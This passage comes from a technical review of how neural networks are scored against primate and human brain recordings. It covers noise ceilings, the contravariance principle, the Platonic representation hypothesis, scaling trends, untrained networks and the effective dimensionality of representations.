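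Network A has the higher average raw score, and it leads by a wide margin in the voxel with good measurements. Dividing each voxel's score by its own ceiling before averaging puts network B ahead because of a difference of 0.08 in the noisy voxel. Averaging the raw scores first and then dividing by the average ceiling would keep A ahead.

The usual remedy is to drop unreliable neurons, but then the score describes only the neurons that remain. Ahmed and colleagues tested how well speech-recognition networks predict spikes in the auditory cortex of squirrel monkeys. They recorded 1,718 multi-units (the pooled spikes at one electrode contact) and kept only those with clearly repeatable responses, 404 for speech and 489 for monkey calls. The best network's median correlation, after correction for noise, was above about 0.7. That is a strong result, and the main findings held under a stricter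 selection, but each group contains fewer than three in ten of the recorded multi-units. Some of the excluded ones may respond reliably to sounds that weren't in the experiment.

There is no obvious cut-off for how reliable a neuron must be to be included. Researchers tested several thresholds with *MouseNet*, a network modelled on the mouse visual cortex, and the noise ceiling changed with each one. For some groups of neurons, the ceiling was highest when the researchers kept only a certain portion of the reliable ones.

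A ceiling also applies only to the stimuli in the test. If a neuron responds to curved outlines and the test set contains only faces and houses, a model that detects faces could reach the ceiling because every curved object in the set is a face. The same model would fail to predict the neuron's response to a round clock. More repeats of the same pictures would make the ceiling more precise but would not reveal this problem.

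Something similar can happen with real benchmarks. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, used a set of IT recordings from Brain-Score in which each object appears on several unrelated backgrounds. They showed the networks the same object in the same pose as the monkey saw, but on a different background. The four networks' scores fell by more than half. IT neurons may well respond to backgrounds too, so the networks' original predictions weren't necessarily wrong. But much of the score did not come from the objects, and dividing by a ceiling would not have shown this, because it would have scaled both sets of scores equally.

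A score given as a percentage of the noise ceiling does not show how well a control with no real brain data would do. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) used CKA to compare language models with fMRI responses to 627 sentences, and ran controls with shuffled brain data. It concluded that only 5 to 13 per cent of its ceiling was specific to the brain.

### Ceilings based on other individuals

Many experiments play a film or story to each person only once, so there are no repeats to split. Researchers then estimate the ceiling from other people's responses. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Yaghoobzadeh and Daliri, 2025) correlated each person's responses in a voxel with the average of everyone else's. Some researchers include the person's own responses in that average. This gives a higher ceiling, partly because the same noise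 is then in both the person's responses and the average.

A model can exceed a ceiling of this kind without being perfect. Suppose two people's voxels carry the same signal, and noise makes up half the variance in each. The two recordings would correlate at 0.50, but a perfect model would correlate with either of them at 0.71 because it has no noise of its own. A model that reaches 0.60 would therefore exceed the correlation between the two people but remain well below the true ceiling.

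Averaging other people's responses removes most of their noise, but the average still differs from any one person's responses. Researchers usually fit an encoding model separately to each person's data, so the model can capture responses peculiar to that person that the average can't. Maier and colleagues show that a ceiling based on the average therefore stays too low however many people take part. This may help explain why the best networks in Höfling and colleagues' study predicted a person's responses at least as well as other people's brains did in almost every area. Some researchers have proposed using such brain-to-brain scores as the pass mark for a model, which is a different purpose from estimating the limit noise imposes.

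TRIBE v2 is a network that predicts fMRI responses to sights, sounds and language. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) reports that the network's predictions matched the average response of a group better than most individual members' recordings did. In one dataset, its correlation with the group average was nearly 0.4, about twice that of the median participant. Each participant's recording contains noise and personal quirks that the network's predictions leave out, so the result doesn't show that the network represents films in a more typically human way than a person does.

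A noise ceiling based on other people's brain responses can be higher when it is estimated with a more flexible method. *Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs* (2025) estimated two ceilings for the same model, using recordings of people watching the film *Life*. One came from a second model, which learned to predict each person's responses from those of the three other participants. The paper describes this ceiling as the more reliable of the two, and only this one was above the first model's accuracy across the brain, which suggests that the model could still improve everywhere.

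Predicting one person from others can still give too low a ceiling. A method common in language research repeats the prediction with more and more people and extrapolates to an infinitely large group. Maier and colleagues found that its formula assumes the predictions stop improving sooner than they do. They suggest this may be why language models often score above their ceilings.

The choice of ceiling also depends on what the model is supposed to predict. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) used repeated measurements to set the ceiling when they predicted responses within the same participants. They used the other participants' data when they tested whether predictions carried over to a new person.

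### Why researchers still need ceilings

Maier and colleagues argue that without a ceiling, a score mixes up the quality of the model with the reliability of the data. Scores from different brain regions or recording methods would then not be comparable. Pospisil and Bair surveyed several datasets and found that the median ratio of signal to noise on a single presentation was 3.5 for the MT neurons but 0.01 for mouse visual cortex recorded with calcium imaging, which tracks neural activity through fluorescence. Electrode recordings from mice that saw nearly the same stimuli had medians of 0.12 and 0.19. The same model would get a much lower raw score on the imaging data, even if it described the neurons equally well.

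Correcting for the noise ceiling can also show that a difference is real. Pospisil and Bair found that a deep network explained 57 per cent of the explainable variance in multi-unit recordings from V4, but only 35 per cent in single neurons. Because these figures are corrected for noise, the gap is unlikely to be due to multi-unit recordings being less noisy, which raw scores alone could not have ruled out.

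In other cases, correcting for the noise ceiling weakens a finding. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) tested whether language models predict a brain area better when the area responds consistently to a concept in different formats. Some areas might have scored well only because their recordings were cleaner, so the researchers divided the scores by a ceiling based on other participants. After this correction, the correlations in the three conditions were 0.46, 0.02 and 0.63. The paper reports all three as positive, but 0.02 is practically zero.

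When researchers know only a lower bound on the ceiling, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range. The lower end is the raw score, since no ceiling can be higher than 1, and the upper end is the raw score divided by the lower bound, capped at 1. A raw correlation of 0.57 with a ceiling of at least 0.816 would give a range of 0.57 to 0.70. If the ceiling could be as low as 0.60, the range would be 0.57 to 0.95, and researchers could not tell whether the model was close to the ceiling.

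## The argument from prediction to human-like representation

A high score, even one close to a sound noise ceiling, establishes only that a fitted mapping can turn a network's activations into good forecasts of brain responses. The larger conclusion, that the network represents the world as people or monkeys do, needs four premises:

1. The network predicts brain responses well on new stimuli.
2. It would be unlikely to do so unless it represented those stimuli as the brain does.
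3. A higher score means a closer likeness.
4. A closer likeness makes the network a better model.

The first premise is a measurement. The argument depends mainly on the second, because good prediction doesn't by itself imply similar representation. A network that represents pictures as IT does should predict IT well, but a network may also predict IT well for some other reason. How strongly a high score supports similarity therefore depends on how often networks unlike the brain also get high scores.

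### What a high score does to the odds

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 networks are brain-like, meaning that they represent the stimuli as the brain does. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the brain-like networks and 80 per cent of the others score high on brain predictivity. Then 90 brain-like networks and 720 others score high. If you pick one of these 810 at random, the chance that it is brain-like is 90/810, or about 11 per cent. If you pick from all 1,000, the chance is 10 per cent, so a high score is very little evidence that a network is brain-like.

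The result changes a great deal if networks unlike the brain seldom score high:

| Share of other networks that score high | Chance of being brain-like after a high score | Chance after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 5% |
| 40% | 20% | 2% |
| 5% | 67% | 1% |
| 1% | 91% | 1% |

When 80 per cent of networks without human-like representations also score high, a low score is stronger evidence than a high one, because a low score halves the probability that a network's representations are human-like and a high score barely raises it. High scores on ten independent benchmarks of this kind would raise that probability from 10 per cent to about 27, but brain benchmarks are not independent. If a network without human-like representations can predict one set of IT recordings, it will probably predict the next set for the same reason.

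Nobody knows the share for real networks. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) argue that it is small because predicting the ventral stream is hard. They compare this to the discovery of DNA's structure, where the X-ray photographs were strong evidence for Watson and Crick's model because a different structure would probably have produced a different pattern of spots. For IT, they cite controls that did worse than the right layer of a trained network: untrained networks, layers that match other brain areas, neurons from other brain areas, and a hypothetical model given every object's category.

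These controls show that not every model can predict IT. But they don't include the most important comparison here, a network that recognises objects equally well using different features.

The third premise, that a higher score means a closer likeness, is a separate assumption. In the earlier example, two small networks that differed only in the strength of one unit got identical regression scores, even though they represented different pictures as most alike. The fourth premise depends on what a "better model" is for.

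### Hard tasks and the contravariance principle

The best evidence for the argument has always been that networks that perform better at a task also tend to predict brain responses better. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that networks that recognised objects better also predicted IT better. Linsley and colleagues recount that a network trained only to classify objects even matched IT responses more closely than one trained directly to predict them. Yamins and Nayebi list similar correlations between task performance and brain predictivity for films, sounds, speech and text. If brain predictivity had nothing to do with likeness to the brain, it would be odd for it to rise as networks got better at something brains do well.

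Cao and Yamins explain the trend with what they call the contravariance principle: harder tasks have fewer solutions. A network can do an easy task, such as telling a circle from a square on a plain grey background, in many unrelated ways. It could detect corners, for example, or measure how much of the frame the shape fills. Most of these methods fail at sorting real photographs into 1,000 categories, with the objects at any angle, size or distance. If the brain and a network both solve the harder task, they are more likely to have solved it in the same way.

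Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. The principle is true automatically on that definition, as they acknowledge. Research still has to establish whether recognising objects is hard enough to leave only a small family of similar solutions. Cao and Yamins describe two extremes. There may be a single best solution, which any successful system must resemble, or many good but very different solutions, in which case the brain's is largely an accident of history. Counting the solutions is not enough to show that they are similar, because even a few can differ greatly.

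Some evidence favours the principle. In the 1990s Olshausen and Field trained a simple network to reproduce its input while keeping its total activity low, and it developed edge detectors much like those in V1. According to Cao and Yamins, deep networks trained on the harder task of recognising objects predict V1 even more accurately, although V1 is at the opposite end of the visual processing chain from object recognition. Yamins and Nayebi also cite experiments on recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. In these experiments, harder tasks made separately trained networks behave more alike internally, even as their weights became more different.

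Whether the principle holds depends on the size of the network. A network with a lot of spare capacity can solve its task in an odd way, so Cao and Yamins expect the best brain models to be just large enough for their task. The theorems of Yamins and Nayebi, which make the principle precise, also assume networks with no redundant parts.

Yamins and Nayebi address the possible objection that today's networks have too many weights for this assumption to be plausible. They argue that the number of units the task requires in each layer should be compared with the layer's width, which is often modest (768 in one common vision network), rather than with the total number of weights. They also point out that larger language models keep improving, which suggests that much of the added capacity is useful. They have not measured how much, and suggest pruning units to find out.

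### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Contravariance concerns systems that solve the same task. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that networks trained on different tasks, and even different kinds of data, are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the world that produced all the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and networks recover more of the world that casts them as they become more capable.

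Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for a network that must do many tasks, which is the contravariance principle again. A larger network is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, more strongly in larger networks, which keeps their spare capacity from producing unusual ones. Huh and colleagues therefore expect extra size to make networks more alike, whereas Cao and Yamins want networks to be no larger than necessary.

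To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues found each image's nearest neighbours, the other images with the most similar activations, in each of 78 vision networks. Networks that did well on a wide range of visual tasks shared more neighbours with one another than weak networks did. The team then compared vision networks with language models by giving the vision networks images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision network's neighbours among the images.

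The overlap reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each item has ten neighbours, one or two of them are shared on average. Among 1,000 unrelated items, chance would give an overlap of about 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

Huh and colleagues collected no new brain data and relied on earlier results, including those from 2014. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), a study of networks trained on electrical recordings from the scalp, explicitly predicts that artificial networks will become more aligned with the human brain as they become more capable. This prediction needs an extra assumption, because networks could converge on a representation that brains don't share. Huh and colleagues note that two systems can't reach the same representation if their inputs contain different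 information. Their mathematical argument applies strictly only when each kind of observation preserves everything about the underlying event, which no photograph or caption does. Most vision networks learn from still photographs, while a monkey learns from a moving scene that it can walk around in and touch.

Even the convergence among artificial networks may be partly a statistical artefact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger networks can look more alike without being so. First, measures such as CKA give a score above zero even for unrelated activations, and this chance score is higher for wider networks because it grows with the number of units relative to the number of stimuli. Second, researchers often report the best match between any two layers, which inflates similarity for the same reason that picking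 a network's best layer inflates its brain score. Deeper networks have more pairs to choose from, with 2,304 for two 48-layer networks compared with 144 for two 12-layer networks.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so that a photograph of a dog might be paired with the caption for a bridge, and repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They counted only similarity above a level that shuffled data rarely reach. After this correction, the upward trend largely disappeared in CKA and other measures that compare all the items at once. Agreement remained about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours are. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are neighbours.

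Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself erase a trend because of how it handles the best match over layers. The chance level of a best match rises with the number of independent directions in a representation, so the correction can subtract more from some models' scores than from others'. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, either middle or final, the trend in CKA kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

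*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) took a third position by distinguishing relations between items from the exact distances between them, both among nearby items and across the whole set. It measured relations across the whole set with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links two networks shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to the evidence from neighbours.

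Researchers still differ widely on how to interpret these findings. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, including convergence with the human brain. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the hypothesis may rest on spurious correlations mistaken for genuine representation. The surviving agreement about neighbours is hard to dismiss as chance, but it comes from comparisons among artificial networks, so only brain data can show whether better networks also become more like the brain.

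### What happened as networks improved

Vision networks have improved greatly since 2014, which makes them a good test. Linsley and colleagues first looked at the public Brain-Score results for IT. Predictivity rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70 per cent, where networks explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' responses, and declined among more accurate networks. The trend lines follow the best-scoring networks at each level of accuracy rather than the average, so a few networks can have a large effect on them.

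People submit networks to Brain-Score under pseudonyms and often without details of the training, so the team repeated the analysis on hundreds of networks from a public library with standard implementations. They also used different recordings, from monkeys that looked at various parts of natural scenes. They measured accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per picture and on which five people had been tested at length. On this test, 111 networks (30 per cent) were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. Predictivity again rose with accuracy and then fell, and the turning point was a network called TResNet.

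Linsley and colleagues then looked for network features that could explain the scores. Among the less accurate networks, accuracy and the amount of training data were both related to IT predictivity. Among the more accurate ones, none of the features they tested was related to it, including the number of weights or layers, the type of architecture and the variety of the training data. But networks in a public library differ in many ways at once, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of any one difference.

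Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided this problem by training more than 600 networks themselves. They varied the architecture, the size and the number of training images, from one per category up to the full ImageNet or EcoSet, a collection chosen to reflect the objects people encounter. They scored each network on recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and on behaviour, measured by how closely its pattern of confusions between objects matched that of primates. All scores were relative to the highest possible value.

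They summarised the results in two curves, where C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations:

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

As C grows, the last term in each formula shrinks towards zero. The behavioural score approaches 1, a perfect match, while the neural score approaches 0.48 and stops. For four amounts of computation, the curves give:

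| Arithmetic operations in training | Behavioural score | Neural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²¹ | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 10²³ | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The behavioural curve is less encouraging than its end point suggests, because halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf also warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. Still, over the last hundredfold increase in the table, the behavioural score gains 0.11, while the neural score gains less than 0.02.

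Adding training images raised neural scores more than enlarging the networks did, and scores for IT rose more with scale than scores for V1 or V2. All the architectures ended up with similar scores, although some convolutional networks already scored fairly high before training. The task also mattered, since training on handwritten digits hardly improved the scores. The contravariance principle predicts this for an easy task, but it could also be because digits look very little like the test images.

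The two studies differ on whether neural scores fall or level off. Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau in their controlled networks, and the decline in Linsley and colleagues' data may come from a feature specific to the most accurate public networks. Neither study found that greater accuracy still brings vision networks closer to IT. Language may be different, since in some studies larger language models have continued to predict fMRI responses better than smaller ones.

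In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, Mineault (2026) estimates that current vision networks explain about half of the variance in IT neurons and says that this share has barely changed in ten years. Yamins and colleagues' network already explained a similar share in 2014. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but networks have become much better over the decade and clearly predict IT neurons little better than before. Mineault concludes that vision models and brains are not converging.

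These results weaken the second premise as well as the hope that scale will help. If networks as different as EVA-02 and MobileNetV3 reach the same score, either they share whatever the score depends on, such as dimensions common to many networks, or at least one of them scores well without representing pictures as IT does. The results also complicate the fourth premise. In Gokce and Schrimpf's networks, errors kept becoming more human-like after the neural scores had levelled off, so more human-like errors did not require a better match to the brain. Linsley and colleagues found the opposite trend when they examined which parts of a picture drive a network's decision, so behaviour can become more human-like on one test and less so on another.

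### Is the principle wrong, or the training?

Linsley and colleagues attribute the plateau to how the networks are trained rather than to neural networks being the wrong kind of model. In one experiment they trained networks to classify ImageNet pictures while relying on the same parts of each picture as people do, a method they call harmonization. The resulting networks predicted IT responses significantly better. This shows that the plateau isn't a fixed limit of neural networks. But harmonization supplies information about human vision directly, so the result doesn't support the idea that training on a hard task is enough to produce a brain-like solution.

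Linsley and colleagues suggest training networks on something closer to a young animal's experience, with moving scenes, changing viewpoints and the chance to act. Computer graphics can now generate such scenes in large quantities. They admit that smaller attempts have had mixed results, but expect larger ones to do better.

Changing the goal of training has not been enough so far. Gokce and Schrimpf trained some networks without labels, by teaching them to recognise two altered versions of the same picture as a pair, and the neural scores levelled off as before. Training on EcoSet, a more natural set of photographs, also made little difference. Scores levelled off at 0.48 for EcoSet and 0.46 for ImageNet. If data and goals are at fault, the remedy will have to be a bigger change than swapping one collection of photographs or one current training method for another.

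Defenders of contravariance can also say that the principle predicts similar solutions only for a shared task, and that the brain and the newest networks no longer share one. Networks can raise their ImageNet accuracy by using backgrounds or watermarks, which are of no use to a monkey looking for food. Up to a point, then, higher ImageNet accuracy would reflect better vision, but further gains would come from such cues. This fits the rise and fall in brain predictivity that Linsley and colleagues describe.

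This defence could excuse almost any result. A defender can conclude that the task was hard enough and of the right kind whenever a network matches the brain, and blame the task whenever it doesn't. To make the principle testable, researchers would have to measure how hard a task is, and how close it is to what the brain does, before looking at the neural scores. Yamins and Nayebi call for standard measures of task difficulty, which nobody has yet developed.

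The recordings could also be partly responsible for the plateau, because a poor test can hide real progress. The V1 and V2 tests that Gokce and Schrimpf used have only 315 texture images and about 100 neurons per area, and Yamins and Nayebi consider this dataset too small and specialised to show reliably which layer corresponds to which area. This explanation is less convincing for IT, where Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal in two sets of recordings from quite different experiments.

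Mineault proposes keeping convergence as the default expectation and studying the exceptions. One exception is that brain responses predict networks less well than networks predict brain responses, which suggests that networks contain many features the brain lacks. IT predictivity has been stuck at about half for a decade, so neuroscientists who want a model of the visual system have good reason not to wait for AI companies to build better networks. They could wait if the Platonic hypothesis held exactly.

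## Generic features and dimensionality as rival explanations

If networks as different as EVA-02 and MobileNetV3 predict IT equally well, the score may depend on something that most networks have in common. Any large system that processes images will respond to edges, brightness, texture and the rough layout of a scene, and a regression can combine thousands of such features to predict a neuron's responses. A network could therefore predict the brain well just because it has many useful features, whether or not it has learned to see as people do. The simplest way to check this is to test untrained networks.

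### What untrained networks can predict

An untrained network has the same architecture as a trained one, but its weights are random. Its units still respond to pictures, because even a random filter responds more strongly to some patterns than to others. If an untrained network predicts a brain area as well as the trained version does, training can't explain the trained network's score.

In 2019, Cadena and colleagues reported in *How well do deep neural networks trained on object recognition* that a network with random weights was as useful for predicting neurons in four mouse visual areas as the same network after training.

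In primates the answer depends on the area. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, found that training made little difference to predictions of macaque V1 but clearly improved those of V2, V4 and IT. Farahat (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a doctoral thesis: random networks of sufficient complexity predict early visual cortex well, but not late visual cortex. Nonaka and colleagues compared 29 networks with their untrained versions in *Brain hierarchy score* (2021) and found that training mattered most for the match between higher layers and higher areas. Training also helped in *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024), which used electrodes inside people's brains. There it raised the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by 0.107 on average, for vision and language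 networks alike. (Untrained language models have complications of their own.)

Some studies have found that untrained networks match V1 better than trained ones. Nils Leutenegger, an independent researcher, reported this result in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), which applied RSA to human fMRI data. Leutenegger later traced it to the analysis, which hadn't subtracted each voxel's average response. When these averages remain in the data, they form a profile common to every response pattern, and the distances between patterns mostly reflect how strongly V1 responds to each picture overall. The same happens in the networks, and more so in the untrained one, which gives it an advantage.

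Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, found that subtracting the averages cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. With ridge regression, the trained network was ahead in both datasets. But in the first dataset, a much simpler model beat both networks. It used only each picture's average brightness and local contrast, and predicted V1 voxels with a median correlation of 0.081, compared with 0.064 for the trained network's features averaged over the picture. These were small networks trained on tiny photographs, so larger ones might do better. Still, a network's V1 score is poor evidence that it has learned to see like a person if brightness and contrast alone can predict V1 better.

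Untrained networks can do better in later areas if they are wide enough. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner tested dozens of very wide ones on recordings from monkeys and people. The convolutional networks came close to classic pretrained models, according to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*. In *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* (2025), random-weight networks beat pretrained classifiers under both regression and RSA, but an evolutionary search had selected their architectures for high brain scores. These networks show how much architecture can contribute, but an arbitrary large network might do much worse.

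### Counting the directions in a representation

Width may help because it gives the regression more independent features to work with. The number of units is a poor guide to this, since two units that always rise and fall together provide only one feature. Researchers therefore use principal component analysis to find the independent directions in which the activations vary across a set of pictures. Each direction has an eigenvalue, λ, which is the variance along it. The effective dimensionality is:

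effective dimensionality = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three representations with four units and the same total variance show how it works:

| Eigenvalues | Sum, squared | Sum of squares | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 0, 0 | 16 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

The middle representation varies in two directions but counts as only 1.6, because one of them has three times the variance of the other.

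Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, calculated the effective dimensionality of 568 network layers from their activations for 10,000 photographs. They also tested how well each layer predicted responses at 168 recording sites in macaque IT. Layers with higher effective dimensionality made better predictions. The relationship held even when they compared the same layer across differently trained networks, so neither depth nor the number of units explains it. It also held among untrained networks, under RSA, and in an object-selective area of the human brain. It was weaker in most other areas and absent in monkey V1, where the test pictures were synthetic textures.

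This could happen even if the networks have no special likeness to the brain. Suppose pictures vary in 100 independent ways and a brain area responds equally to ten of them. A network that captures 20 of the 100 at random will include two of the area's ten on average, while one that captures 80 at random will include eight. Given enough data, regression will pick out the relevant features, so the larger network will explain four times as much of the variance on average.

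Elmoznino and Bonner ran simulations based on this idea. They point out that high-dimensional networks should generally predict neurons better even if the brain's own representation is low-dimensional. If so, a high score could come from having many features, most of which the brain lacks. They don't regard high dimensionality as a mere artefact, though, because high-dimensional layers were also better in their tests at learning new categories from 50 pictures each, and any animal's visual system has to learn new categories. But they didn't measure the brain's dimensionality, so the brain may learn new categories in some other way.

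Other researchers have not found the same relationship. Conwell, Prince and colleagues saw no correlation between effective dimensionality and brain predictivity across a varied set of trained networks. Elmoznino and Bonner replied that architecture affects the eigenvalues in ways unrelated to learning, so effective dimensionality is comparable only between similar networks, and that most of the networks in their own study were of one type. They had also averaged each feature over the whole image before measuring dimensionality, whereas the other team's measure combined the variety of features with their variation across space. Canatar and colleagues, responding to a 2022 preprint of the dimensionality study, also found little correlation in their data, which included transformers and was not averaged over space.

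These results can all be correct if dimensionality correlates with predictivity within a family of networks but not across families. Dimensionality would then be less useful for explaining leaderboards, which compare networks from many families.

Effective dimensionality also depends on the scale of the units. If the four units in the last row of the table vary independently, multiplying one of them by ten raises its variance to 100 and lowers the effective dimensionality from 4 to about 1.06. This rescaling doesn't change the predictions of an unpenalised regression.

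### How prediction error splits across directions

Canatar and colleagues explain mathematically why the eigenvalues alone can't determine how well a network predicts the brain. Their theory applies to ridge regression and breaks a network's activations into patterns across the pictures. One pattern might be high for animals and low for vehicles, for example. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, λᵢ, which measures how strongly the network's activations follow it. It also has an alignment, Wᵢ, which is the share of the variance in the brain's responses that follows the same pattern. The prediction error, as a share of the variance in the responses, is then:

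error = W₁E₁ + W₂E₂ + …

Eᵢ = κ² / [(1 − γ)(pλᵢ + κ)²]

Here p is the number of training pictures, and κ and γ depend on p, the ridge penalty and the full set of eigenvalues. Eᵢ measures how much of a pattern the regression has not yet learned. It is small when λᵢ is large, because regression learns strong patterns from fewer pictures.

Suppose two networks have the same eigenvalues, and each has a strong pattern with an E of 0.1 and a weak pattern with an E of 0.8. In network A, 80 per cent of the brain's variance follows the strong pattern and the rest follows the weak one, so the error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.24. In network B, only 40 per cent follows the strong pattern, so the error is 0.52. The networks have the same effective dimensionality, but B's error is more than twice as large because less of the brain's variance follows its strong pattern.

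Two networks can also reach the same error in different ways. Suppose one network has an error of 0.24 on a single pattern and 0 on three others, while a second has an error of 0.06 on each of the four. Both have a total error of 0.24 and would get the same brain predictivity score, but the first may miss, say, the difference between animals and vehicles, while the second is slightly wrong on all four patterns.

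Canatar and colleagues separate such cases by describing the error terms with two numbers. The radius is the square root of the sum of the squared error terms, and the dimension is the effective dimensionality formula applied to the error terms instead of the eigenvalues. The first network has a radius of 0.24 and a dimension of 1, and the second has a radius of 0.12 and a dimension of 4. The radius times the square root of the dimension is 0.24 for both.

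The team tested the theory on 516 layers from 32 networks. The theory's predicted errors closely matched the measured ones, with an R² of 0.97 for V4 and IT and 0.9 for V1 and V2. Adversarially trained networks, which resist small misleading changes to an image, predicted V2, V4 and IT about as well as standard networks did, but their errors were concentrated in fewer patterns. However, networks with equal errors differed less than the team had expected, perhaps because the networks have similar designs or because the mathematics ties the radius and dimension together.

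The theory also helps explain what training adds. Canatar and colleagues calculated the error that would result from combining the eigenvalues of a trained ResNet-50 with the alignments of an untrained one, and vice versa. For IT, the trained network's alignments gave a lower error with either network's eigenvalues, while swapping the eigenvalues made little difference. Training therefore helped mainly by making the network vary along patterns that predict IT responses, and hardly at all by spreading its variance over more patterns. This is good evidence that dimensionality does not fully explain how well networks predict IT.

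The eigenvalues mattered more in V1, where early layers predicted responses better than late ones and their eigenvalues accounted for most of the advantage. But the V1 and V2 data included only 135 texture images, and the theory leaves out noise in the neurons.

Rankings may also change with the size of the dataset. When there are few training pictures, regression learns little about a network's weak patterns, so a network whose weak patterns matter for predicting brain responses scores poorly. With more pictures, it could outscore a network that had ranked above it.

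### Dimensions that networks share

Better alignment with IT could still be generic if almost every trained network acquires the same patterns. Chen and Bonner tested this in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* using more than 200,000 principal components from networks with different starting weights, architectures and tasks. They predicted each component from the activations of the other networks in its set, and called the median accuracy its universality. They also predicted it from the fMRI responses of each of eight people. The usual procedure predicts brain responses from network features, so a network can benefit from having very many features, but it gains nothing from them when its components are predicted from brain responses.

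Most components were specific to one network, and the brain data could not predict them. Only a few were both widely shared and brain-like, and hardly any were brain-like but specific to one architecture or task.

Part of this pattern arises because components with high variance tend to be easier to predict, both from other networks and from brains. Across the three sets of trained networks, universality correlated with similarity to the brain at 0.61 to 0.68. After Chen and Bonner controlled for each component's rank by variance, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40.

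Untrained networks also share components, because natural pictures produce similar activity in any stack of random filters. But these components were much less brain-like than those shared by trained networks. In the later layers they mainly reflected broad gradients of brightness, whereas those of trained networks grouped pictures of people, animals, food and sports. Image statistics and random filters therefore can't account for the components that trained networks share.

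Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined what networks share. They reduced each of 162 networks to 50 dimensions that describe how it groups 22,248 pictures of objects, then asked people to look for a theme in the pictures that scored highest on each of a sample of these dimensions. Raters judged that 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions had no clear theme, compared with only 4 per cent of the most universal ones. Most of the universal dimensions corresponded at least partly to kinds of object, such as animals or food.

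In each network, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted macaque IT better than the other half. The universal half was also better at predicting which of three objects people would choose as the odd one out. It was correct 42 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the other half and 33 per cent for guessing. Architecture, size and accuracy on ImageNet did not explain which networks had more universal dimensions. Universality increased in eight of nine cases when researchers gave networks extra training to match human similarity judgements.

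One can take these findings as evidence of convergence, since networks with different architectures and training objectives learn the same dimensions, which are also found in the brain. This is probably because the dimensions reflect how the world is organised, with its separate kinds of animals, foods and tools. This explanation is close to the Platonic hypothesis, although Mahner and colleagues consider the convergence "far from complete".

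The other reading is that networks and brains share a generic core, and that brain scores measure little else. When Chen and Bonner kept only each network's five or ten most universal dimensions and discarded the rest, often hundreds, its RSA score hardly fell and in many cases rose slightly. Two networks could therefore have the same core, differ in everything else and still get similar brain scores.

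Mahner and colleagues found that dimensions specific to one network contribute as much as the universal ones to how that network groups pictures. The brain's visual representations also have far more than ten dimensions. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025), Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner aligned different people's fMRI responses and found shared dimensions across the whole spectrum, from those with the most variance to those with very little. An RSA score that ten dimensions can produce therefore doesn't test most of the structure that people share.

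The two readings are compatible. The evidence that networks learn a common core is strong, at least for networks built for useful tasks and trained on photographs. Other networks could share features that brains lack. For example, Chen and Bonner note that networks trained to count red pixels would all have the same useless dimension. Even when networks share a core, their remaining dimensions may not converge, and standard scores can't show whether they do.

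### Separating trained from random networks

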